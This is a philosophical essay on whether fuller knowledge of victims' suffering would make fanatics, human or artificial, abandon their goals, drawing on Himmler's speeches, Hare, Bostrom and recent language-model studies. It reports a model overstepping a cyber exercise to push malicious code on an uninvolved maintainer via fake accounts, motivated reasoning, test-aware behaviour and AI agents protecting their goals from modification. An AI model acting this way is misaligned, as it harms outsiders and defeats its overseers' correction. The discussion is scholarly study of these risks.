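On 4 October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, openly told senior SS officers at Posen, in occupied Poland, that the regime was exterminating the Jews. He said that most of the officers knew what it was to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses lying together. He told them that going through this had made them hard and that, apart from a few cases of human weakness, they had remained decent. He called it a glorious page of their history that nobody would ever write.

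These men knew what they were doing. Himmler presented the killing as a duty, not a source of profit. He said that SS men had no right to take even a fur, a watch or a cigarette from the dead for themselves, and that any who did would be executed. Looting was common in practice, but the ideal he described was fanatical because its followers had to overcome both greed and pity.

But the experience Himmler described in detail was that of the killers. He spoke of the corpses as something his officers had to endure. Hannah Arendt wrote in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that Himmler dealt with his men's pity by turning it towards themselves, so that instead of thinking what horrible things they did to people, they could think what horrible things they had to watch. A killer who pities himself is distressed, but he is not representing to himself what his victims wanted.

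Himmler also complained that every German had one decent Jew he wanted to spare, and that none of the people who talked this way had seen the killing. He evidently thought that knowing Jews personally threatened the policy. This is good evidence for Hare, because if knowing a victim as a person did not tend to weaken the ideal, Himmler would not have needed to warn his officers about it or praise them for becoming hard. The students in McAuliffe and colleagues' study, who felt less concern when they tried to stay detached, were doing something similar on a very small scale.

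Two days later, in the same city, Himmler told a meeting of Nazi party leaders why the regime was killing women and children as well as men. He said he did not think it right to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge on the Germans' sons and grandsons. He had considered the children's point of view enough to see that they would hate their parents' murderers. But he used this understanding only to predict a danger, as Epley and colleagues' participants did with their rivals, and that danger became his reason for killing the children.

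Taken together, the speeches suggest suppression of the victims' suffering more than full representation of it. Himmler also justified the murders with a false claim, that the Jews had wanted to destroy the German people. By Hare's standards, he was an impure fanatic on both counts. It is less clear that imagining the suffering fully would have made him give up his ideal. His officers had seen more of their victims' suffering than almost any of the regime's opponents had, and most of them learned to bear the sight.

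## Would a better-informed artificial reasoner give up a fanatical goal?

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, described an ideal moral thinker, the archangel, who has superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, the archangel immediately sees every feature, including the consequences of each possible action, and adopts a universal prescription that he can accept whatever role he is to occupy. Hare held that the right thing for us to do is whatever the archangel would pronounce if he considered our case. If thought and knowledge make the archangel moral, an AI system with enough of both should abandon any goal that its victims' preferences outweigh.

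Suppose engineers build an AI system whose one final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, is to return a river valley to its state before anyone settled there. The system predicts perfectly what will happen to the farmers if it floods their land, including who will fall ill, how long each of them will grieve, and what each would give to stay. It floods the valley anyway. Its goal resembles a fanatic's ideal because neither depends on anyone's interests.

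Hare's argument could stop this system only if four things were true of it:

1. It makes moral judgements, using "ought" both universally and prescriptively.
2. It has preferences in Hare's sense, including preferences about what happens to itself.
3. It represents the farmers' suffering in a way that gives it matching preferences.
4. It weighs those preferences equally with its own goal.

### What more intelligence would supply

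Greater intelligence would certainly make the system better at talking about morality, but it might not make the system care about it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, allows that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics. But Dung compares one that didn't care about the answers to an amoralist who uses "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, roughly to mean what other people consider obligatory. Hare's argument that being moral serves one's own interests does not extend to the impossibly clever devils he imagined, and a superintelligence might be clever enough to seem moral for as long as that was useful.

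Sobel points out in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism* that nothing in the idea of an archangel requires him to make moral judgements. If Hare's argument works, it shows only that archangels who do make them will never disagree. According to Moral Apologetics, Hare's son John argues that wanting to think like the archangel is itself an ideal. If he is right, the valley system would need a second ideal before it could criticise the one it has.

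Preferences seem easier for an artificial system to have. In a passage that Munzer quotes, Hare writes that "to have a preference is to accept a prescription", which does not mention feelings. Dung favours a similarly undemanding account of goals, on which attributing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. By that standard, the valley system prefers a wild valley.

But Hare's argument also depends on the system caring what happens to itself. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. It would usually still protect itself, but only as a means to its goal, since it cannot flood the valley once someone has switched it off. If we ask such an agent what it prefers for the case in which it is one of the farmers, it has no self-concern to draw on, so it would prefer the valley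 to be flooded in that case too. The Nazi of 1963 gives the same kind of answer when he consents to his own death, but he has to overcome a wish to live that the machine lacks.

The farmers' suffering raises a different difficulty. If the system has no experiences, Hare can plausibly say that it does not know what suffering is like, however well it predicts when a farmer will cry out. Someone blind from birth might learn to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones with an instrument that measures wavelengths, but would still not know how red looks, however many measurements they took. If the engineers somehow gave the system the capacity to feel pain, it would learn what pain is like. Whether it then wanted to avoid pain it was not currently feeling would depend on how they had built it.

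Even if the system acquires the farmers' preferences, it still has to weigh them equally with its goal, and it is hard to say what equal weight would mean. In decision theory, a utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Multiplying every number by the same positive amount changes none of the agent's choices. One system might give a restored valley a utility of 1 and another might give it 1,000,000, with 0 for an unrestored valley in both. With only this goal, the two systems would behave identically in every situation. But if the farmers' preferences are then included and add up to 5,000, they outweigh the goal in the first system but not in the second.

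People face a version of this problem when they compare their desires with one another's, but they can rely on having similar bodies and lives. The machine has no such similarity to the farmers. Software agents could also make exact copies of themselves, as Bostrom observes. If each copy of the machine wanted a wild valley, adding up preferences would make the flood right once there were enough copies. Hare counts a desire twice when two people have it, so he would need a reason to count the copies' desire only once.

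Sobel quotes *Moral Thinking* as including partiality to self among the weaknesses the archangel lacks. An artificial agent might be free of that weakness and still be wholly partial to its goal. To make it an archangel, engineers would also have to remove its partiality to the goal, and making the agent more intelligent would not do that.

### Ignorant or amoral?

The valley system does not claim that it ought to flood the valley, and it can do so without any justification. Hare can therefore call it an amoralist and need not say that it lacks knowledge. He can seldom do this with human fanatics, because they want to be in the right.

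This answer is consistent with Hare's theory but does not protect the farmers. Dung makes a similar point about internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could say that it was not making a genuine moral judgement, but Dung remarks that this "is not comforting."

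The case is harder if the engineers have also trained the system to argue that everyone ought to restore valleys. Suppose the system knows from experience what pain is like, and still says the valleys ought to be restored in the imagined case where it is a farmer. Hare can no longer call it an amoralist, unless he says that it does not really mean "ought". He also has no better evidence that it lacks knowledge than he had for the commander who had once been a prisoner.

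Hare's theory is nevertheless compatible with the best-known argument that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He imagines a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

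The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He argues that even if some moral facts move anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could plan very well and still lack a faculty needed to comprehend them fully. He could give Hare the same reply about suffering. The valley system may lack full knowledge in Hare's sense, but it does not need that knowledge to predict what the farmers will do or to defeat their attempts to stop it.

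In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Dung adds some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward a system for certain results and can train it to excel at earning almost any reward they choose. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect rewards by circling indefinitely. Dung admits that skill at a wide range of real tasks might require a narrower choice of rewards. A system that understands farmers needs much broader abilities than one that circles in a game, so we can't infer from the game which goals are compatible with those abilities.

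### Why an agent might protect its goal

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether an agent that starts with a bad goal will keep it. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, the robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent any change to it.

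This creates a problem for Hare that he did not have to consider with human fanatics. Suppose he is right that nobody can fully represent the farmers' suffering without coming to want it to stop. A system intelligent enough to discover this would have a reason not to represent their suffering fully, and it could predict their behaviour from statistics instead. If conditional reflection is true, then, the system would be more careful about what it learned. It would resemble the clever man who refuses to read reports from the camps, except that it would still have all the information it needed for its plans.

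People may do something similar. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill on whether people will come to agree about what is good, suggests that if moral beliefs are motivating in themselves, people might prefer not to learn facts that would lead them to act against their own interests. Its example is our reluctance to hear lectures about how much we should donate to charity.

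Agents sometimes change their goals instead of protecting them, but mostly as part of a bargain. *Rational agents have universal drives* mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. None of these agents changes its goals because it understands what its victims suffer. Bostrom also mentions an agent whose existing goals include becoming motivated by compassion. That agent might welcome Hare's argument, but it was not a fanatic to begin with.

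Humans seem much less protective of their goals than the chess robot is. Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we do not know precisely what they are. A fanatic is more like the robot than most people are. He knows precisely what he values, or thinks he does, and may avoid books and people that could change his mind.

### Could a capable reasoner revise its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that bribing its opponent would make it win, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can consider such actions outside the game could not also think that some things are more important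 than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon are right that it would be arbitrary to allow the machine one kind of thought and not the other. But Dung replies that a machine may be able to reconsider its goal and still have no motive to change it. If all it wants is to win at Go, the thought that other things matter more is, to it, just a sentence that many humans would accept. Müller and Cannon recognise this possibility but say it needs further argument, since many philosophers have held that really knowing what is right provides a motive to do it. Hare cannot help them much here, because he had no argument that anyone must ask what he ought to do.

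Others appeal to experience. Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that people who accept a practical version of the thesis cannot see education and knowledge as ways to improve morally. According to Dung, Aaronson also pointed out that very few great scientists supported Nazism, and that most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left.

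This evidence is weaker than it looks. A law of April 1933 removed most Jewish scholars from German universities, so many of those who left had little choice, whatever their moral insight. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Even if learning does tend to make people more humane, it may do so by guiding a concern for others that they already have, and an artificial agent might lack that concern.

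Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more detailed argument that does not assume the machine starts with any concern for people. He first points out that most goals are too complex to program in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples, or clips too small to hold paper, count as paperclips. So the machine must learn what its goal is. But it cannot learn a final goal by checking whether that goal serves a further one, because the further one would then be the final goal. Petersen suggests that it must look for coherence instead, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together.

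A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen argues that for software that can split and duplicate itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between a past self and a designer. When the machine works out its goal, it will therefore consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and will conclude that they wanted useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss, it will notice that other people shaped her goals too. It ends up trying to make everyone's goals cohere, which Petersen thinks may simply be ethical reasoning.

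If this worked, the machine would take on other people's preferences without Hare's prescriptive "I". But it is doubtful that noticing other people's goals would lead the machine to adopt them. Humans understand that natural selection shaped us to have descendants, yet many of us use contraception without feeling that we have misunderstood our own goals. Petersen also cites Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. Coherence alone would not correct him, so the argument depends on the claim that the lines between agents are blurred.

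Petersen estimates only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and his argument does not cover machines with goals simple enough to specify completely. Engineers might manage this for the valley by giving the system a precise map and a target for every square metre. His argument is most promising for a machine still uncertain about its goal. Such a machine is not yet a fanatic, and it has less reason to protect a goal it may have misunderstood.

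### What extrapolation would do to a human fanatic

Petersen compares this kind of reasoning to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2004. Roughly, Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

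A man might want heretics burned because he thinks they bring the plague. If he knew more, he would know that they don't, and he might no longer want them burned. If he thought faster, he might notice that he excuses his brother for the same beliefs. So far, extrapolation works on him the way Hare's argument works on an impure fanatic.

But the man may also be ashamed that the screams trouble him, and wish his faith were strong enough for him to watch calmly. Himmler praised his officers for having become hard in this way. If the AI makes the man more like the person he wishes he were, it may remove the pity that was holding him back. Growing up further with other people could have the opposite effect, depending on which people.

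It is also unclear what counts as knowing more. A fanatic who already has the facts about the heretics will not change if the AI adds only those facts, but he may well change if it extrapolates how he would think after living through each heretic's death. He could then complain that the AI had converted him rather than informed him, much as he would complain about a machine that extrapolated his victims by having them live through his religious experiences. Hare thought that fully knowing what the victims suffer would convert him without further interference. Anyone who doubts this has to decide whether to include the victims' experiences in the extrapolation, and that decision may determine whether the fanatic keeps his ideal.

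An informed fanatic who kept his ideal would have less influence under Yudkowsky's proposal than under Hare's method. Hare adds up preferences, so enough people who mildly want to be rid of a sect can outweigh its members' wish to live. Yudkowsky looks for agreement, and he wanted stopping an action to take much less of it than requiring one. The sect's members would presumably still want to live if they knew more, so their wishes could block the killing even if millions of people favoured it. But fanatics would benefit from the same rule, since people who thought it sinful to cure a certain disease might be able to block the cure.

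The fanatic might also reject his idealised self. Forethought suspects that many people would find their idealised selves undesirably alien and would not follow their advice. It has no survey evidence for this, but it is very plausible for fanatics. If the man who wants heretics burned learned that he would pity them after a thousand years of reflection, he might conclude that the devil would have corrupted him in that time. He could agree to reflect only with an adviser who never questions his faith. Forethought notes that politicians already choose advisers who broadly share their outlook.

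### Would everyone's reflection lead to the same place?

Hare would expect the extrapolated fanatic and his extrapolated victims to agree. Sobel finds this surprising because Hare did not believe in moral facts on which their opinions could converge. A realist may hope that people's opinions will converge on the truth, as they sometimes do in science, although many realists think that even excellent judges could go on disagreeing.

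Forethought doubts that people's moral views would converge, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the correct morality may seem so strange to most people that they will not want to act on it. If there are not, people who begin with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might disagree about which experiences are happiest and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Hare's archangels might disagree too, as Gibbard's pair did about the forest, if logic does not settle how to compare and count people's preferences.

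People's present agreement about values is weak evidence that they would still agree after reflection. Most people value health and wealth, but Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different final goals will want them. It compares moral reflection to walking from a shared starting point. Two people will still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and superintelligent assistants could let them do vastly more.

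Past moral progress is more encouraging, but imagination was not its only cause. Forethought attributes much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to the victims, who persuaded, protested, went on strike and built movements. Ideals can also change under pressure, without anyone being shown what it is like to be someone else. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice for much of the nineteenth century, until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

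Forethought puts more hope in trade than in convergence. If most people wanted a pleasant, conventional society and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other reachable galaxy. A fanatic is hard to trade with because his ideal applies to everyone. A man who wants no heretics to exist anywhere loses something if they get a galaxy of their own, and a second galaxy for himself would not make up for it. He might still accept the deal, as the defeated military system does, if he expected to get nothing by refusing.

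## What tests of language models show about knowing and caring

The machine that floods the valley is hypothetical, but large language models, which learn to produce text from a vast body of human writing, can already describe almost any kind of suffering. Companies also give them long tasks in which they can harm people. Researchers can therefore test whether a model that can describe a harm avoids causing it.

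### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The testers deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

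Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this mistake explained the attack, the model would resemble an impure fanatic who is wrong about the facts, and correcting the mistake should stop the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearer information about its situation would change what the model did. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model resume its task while another program simulated the outside world, or asked it directly about the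 maintainer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification.

After about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

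In Hare's early paper, the interpreter in the prison camp could tell the commander what his order would do, but could not forbid it. Describing the consequences to Mythos 5 had no effect on its own, while a prohibition nearly always worked.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

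### Knowing when asked and knowing when acting

Hare could say that Mythos 5 had the relevant information but did not bring it to mind, like the official who believes an accurate report about a camp and signs deportation orders without thinking of it. The models' written reasoning gives this some support. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

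When models did consider the maintainer, they often used invalid arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of these arguments, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a legitimate exercise would never require attacking an uninvolved person, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

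The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the maintainer was real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever reasoning let the model finish its task, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained it. If they are right, the model's failure to represent its victim is more than simple ignorance, and it would explain away any further facts it was given.

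More thinking did not obviously help either. The researchers ran nearly all the models at their highest reasoning setting. When they questioned Mythos 5 after each step, it became more likely over the course of the task to answer that the maintainer was simulated, even though its summary contained all 16 clarifications. They did not compare long with short reasoning, so the experiment cannot show that thinking longer made the model worse, but it does show that a model can think at length and still attack.

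None of this contradicts Hare's account of moral judgement. "This would harm a real person" and "this is outside the exercise" are factual statements, which anyone can accept without accepting a prescription. Mythos 5 is also a poor example of a fanatic, because it was pursuing an assigned task rather than an ideal it prescribed for everyone, and it mostly dropped the attack when told to. The gap between its answers and its conduct matters here mainly because it shows how little we learn about an artificial agent's motives by asking whether it understands the harm it does.

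Later models attacked less in a second study, in which Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra (an OpenAI model) in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

The newer Claude models might care more about outsiders, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves better because it suspects a test has not necessarily learned anything about the people it could harm.

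### Does a model have preferences to weigh?

Conditional reflection can apply to a language model only if the model has its own preferences and they are stable enough to have a strength.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They assumed that the utility a model assigns to an outcome varies a little from one choice to the next around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μx and μy, with variances σx² and σy², the probability that the model chooses x is

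P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for instance, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. Strength of preference here means how reliably a model chooses one thing over another, and says nothing about feeling.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

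Such preferences are less stable than this suggests. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models while varying the task in which each choice arose, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks. But Hare's method of weighing preferences depends on the rates at which one outcome is traded for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, and the models' rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one.

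Even a stable ranking of outcomes may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured how seven models ranked outcomes, many of them about saving the lives of particular groups. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred work done for a high-ranking outcome to work done for a low-ranking one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

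The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and the judges preferred that work to work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The models also responded to a direct instruction, but the prospect of saving lives they supposedly valued made no detectable difference.

Models do act on preferences when they choose what to do next. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. They also favoured questions written in a distressed tone. Hare's fanatic has to give up his goal, but a model gives up nothing it was pursuing when it answers a distressed person instead of someone else,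 even if that choice might look like compassion.

### Changing places

Some of these preferences seem to violate universalizability. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

"Japan" is a proper name, so Hare would ask which universal property of the Japanese justifies the difference. If the model answered that they live longer, we could describe two unnamed countries, give the longer lives first to one and then to the other, and see whether the model prefers whichever country has them. We could test the model's preference for itself in the same way, by describing a person and an AI system with equal wellbeing at stake and switching which of them makes the choice.

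Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a more everyday role swap in *ELEPHANT*, a study of how language models flatter their users. They presented moral conflicts to models from each party's point of view in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong.

Hare's creditor makes a similar mistake, except that he favours himself and the models favour whoever is asking. A developer could presumably remove this inconsistency by training a model to give both parties the same verdict. That would not show that the model cared about either of them, since the Nazi who agrees to go to the camp also passes a role-swap test.

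### Training that changes conduct and leaves knowledge alone

Developers can make a model much more or less humane without telling it anything new about suffering. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues discovered that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure computer code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) built on this discovery.

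The OpenAI team reproduced this with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The team also found a pattern of activity inside the models, which it linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the malicious models better behaved.

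Training models on insecure code led them to give malicious answers, and an equally narrow fix of 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress those answers completely. The models changed without learning anything about victims, whereas Hare hoped to reform fanatics through knowledge of their victims' suffering.

The damage does not seem to come from lost knowledge either. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training two models to imitate malicious characters barely changed their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 that had become harmful through narrow training rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did.

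Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers were harmless in themselves. As the wrong answers in mathematics became more obviously wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model had learned to state falsehoods, but in multiple-choice tests it still gave the true answers a higher probability.

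The researchers then taught the model false versions of 12 recent events, using two sets of training examples for each. One set came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other came from a coherent story in which it was true. The story-based examples produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because they brought the model closer to believing the falsehood, rather than asserting it while still believing the truth.

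These studies show that a language model can become malicious while keeping its factual knowledge, but they didn't measure the kind of knowledge Hare's argument depends on. A model could still know chemistry and the date of an election after losing the ability to work out what a frightened person wants. None of the studies tested whether the malicious models could still do that as well as before.

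Training can also make good conduct harder to undo. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model rewarded for beneficial traits and later trained to give bad medical advice. Its score on a test of professional health questions fell by 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a model without the earlier training, and its broader behaviour suffered much less. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that a model could stay humane under pressure simply because of how it was trained.

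A humane answer is therefore weak evidence for Hare's view, since a model may condemn a persecution because its developers rewarded such answers, or because it was trained on human writing in which decent people give them. Indifferent behavior is equally weak evidence against his view. The model may not have represented the victims' situation when it acted, or, if it has no experiences, Hare can say that it never knew what suffering was like. As with the psychopathic prisoners, we need to distinguish working out what someone feels from being moved by it.

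### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose researchers take a model that has had no training in being helpful or humane, and train it to pursue the goal of restoring a simulated river valley. They test it to make sure that it floods farms when this serves the goal. They then make four copies and give each a different kind of further training:

1. The first copy learns to predict what individual farmers want and what they would give up to get it. The researchers reward accurate predictions only, and remove all praise, blame and sympathy from the examples.
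2. The second learns to predict equally difficult facts about the valley's soil and water.
3. The third learns to give humane answers to moral questions, without any new information about the farmers.
4. The fourth receives no further training.

The researchers then give each copy control of a new simulated valley with farmers it has not encountered before. While it runs the valley, they measure how accurately it predicts which trades these farmers would accept, and how much of its goal it gives up to spare them.

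If representing other people's preferences is enough to change what an agent wants, the first copy should spare more farms than the second and fourth. It should also give up more for farmers who mind the flooding more, and show more restraint as its predictions improve. If humane conduct has to come from humane training, only the third copy should change. If the first copy predicts the farmers' choices accurately in a quiz but not while it is flooding their land, its indifference may come from failing to represent their preferences while it acts. That kind of failure is one explanation of what Mythos 5 did.

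The first and third copies might both spare the farmers, so the researchers also need to test a preference that humane training would not favour. They could use the hateful pamphlet in the sealed vault, if somebody in the valley wanted it to survive. On Hare's principles, a model that fully represents that wish should give it some weight. A model that spares the farmers but gives that wish no weight is probably following the values it learned in training.

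The same set-up could test the effects of vivid accounts and longer reasoning. The researchers could give the model a farmer's situation as a list of facts or as a first-person story with the same facts. If the story makes the model spare the farm but does not improve its predictions, the writing style changed its choice, not better knowledge of the farmer. They could also vary how long the model reasons before acting, and check whether extra reasoning improves its predictions or only produces more excuses.

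This experiment has two serious practical problems. First, models increasingly recognise tests. The researchers would have to discard runs in which the model suspected one, but they could miss some because the suspicion might never appear in its written reasoning. Second, even without humane training, a model has learned from millions of passages in which people hear about suffering and want it to stop, so learning about the farmers might lead it to imitate those people. To rule this out, the researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text without such reactions, which would be expensive and might leave too little text about people for the model to understand farmers at all.

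A positive result under those conditions would be remarkable, because it would mean that accurate representation had changed the goals of a mind with no human upbringing and no reward for kindness. A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the first copy predicted every trade the farmers would make, even while it was working, and flooded their land anyway, Hare could reply that it had never felt anything and so did not know what they would suffer. But then he could not cite the copies that acted humanely as evidence for his view, since they would have felt no more than it did.
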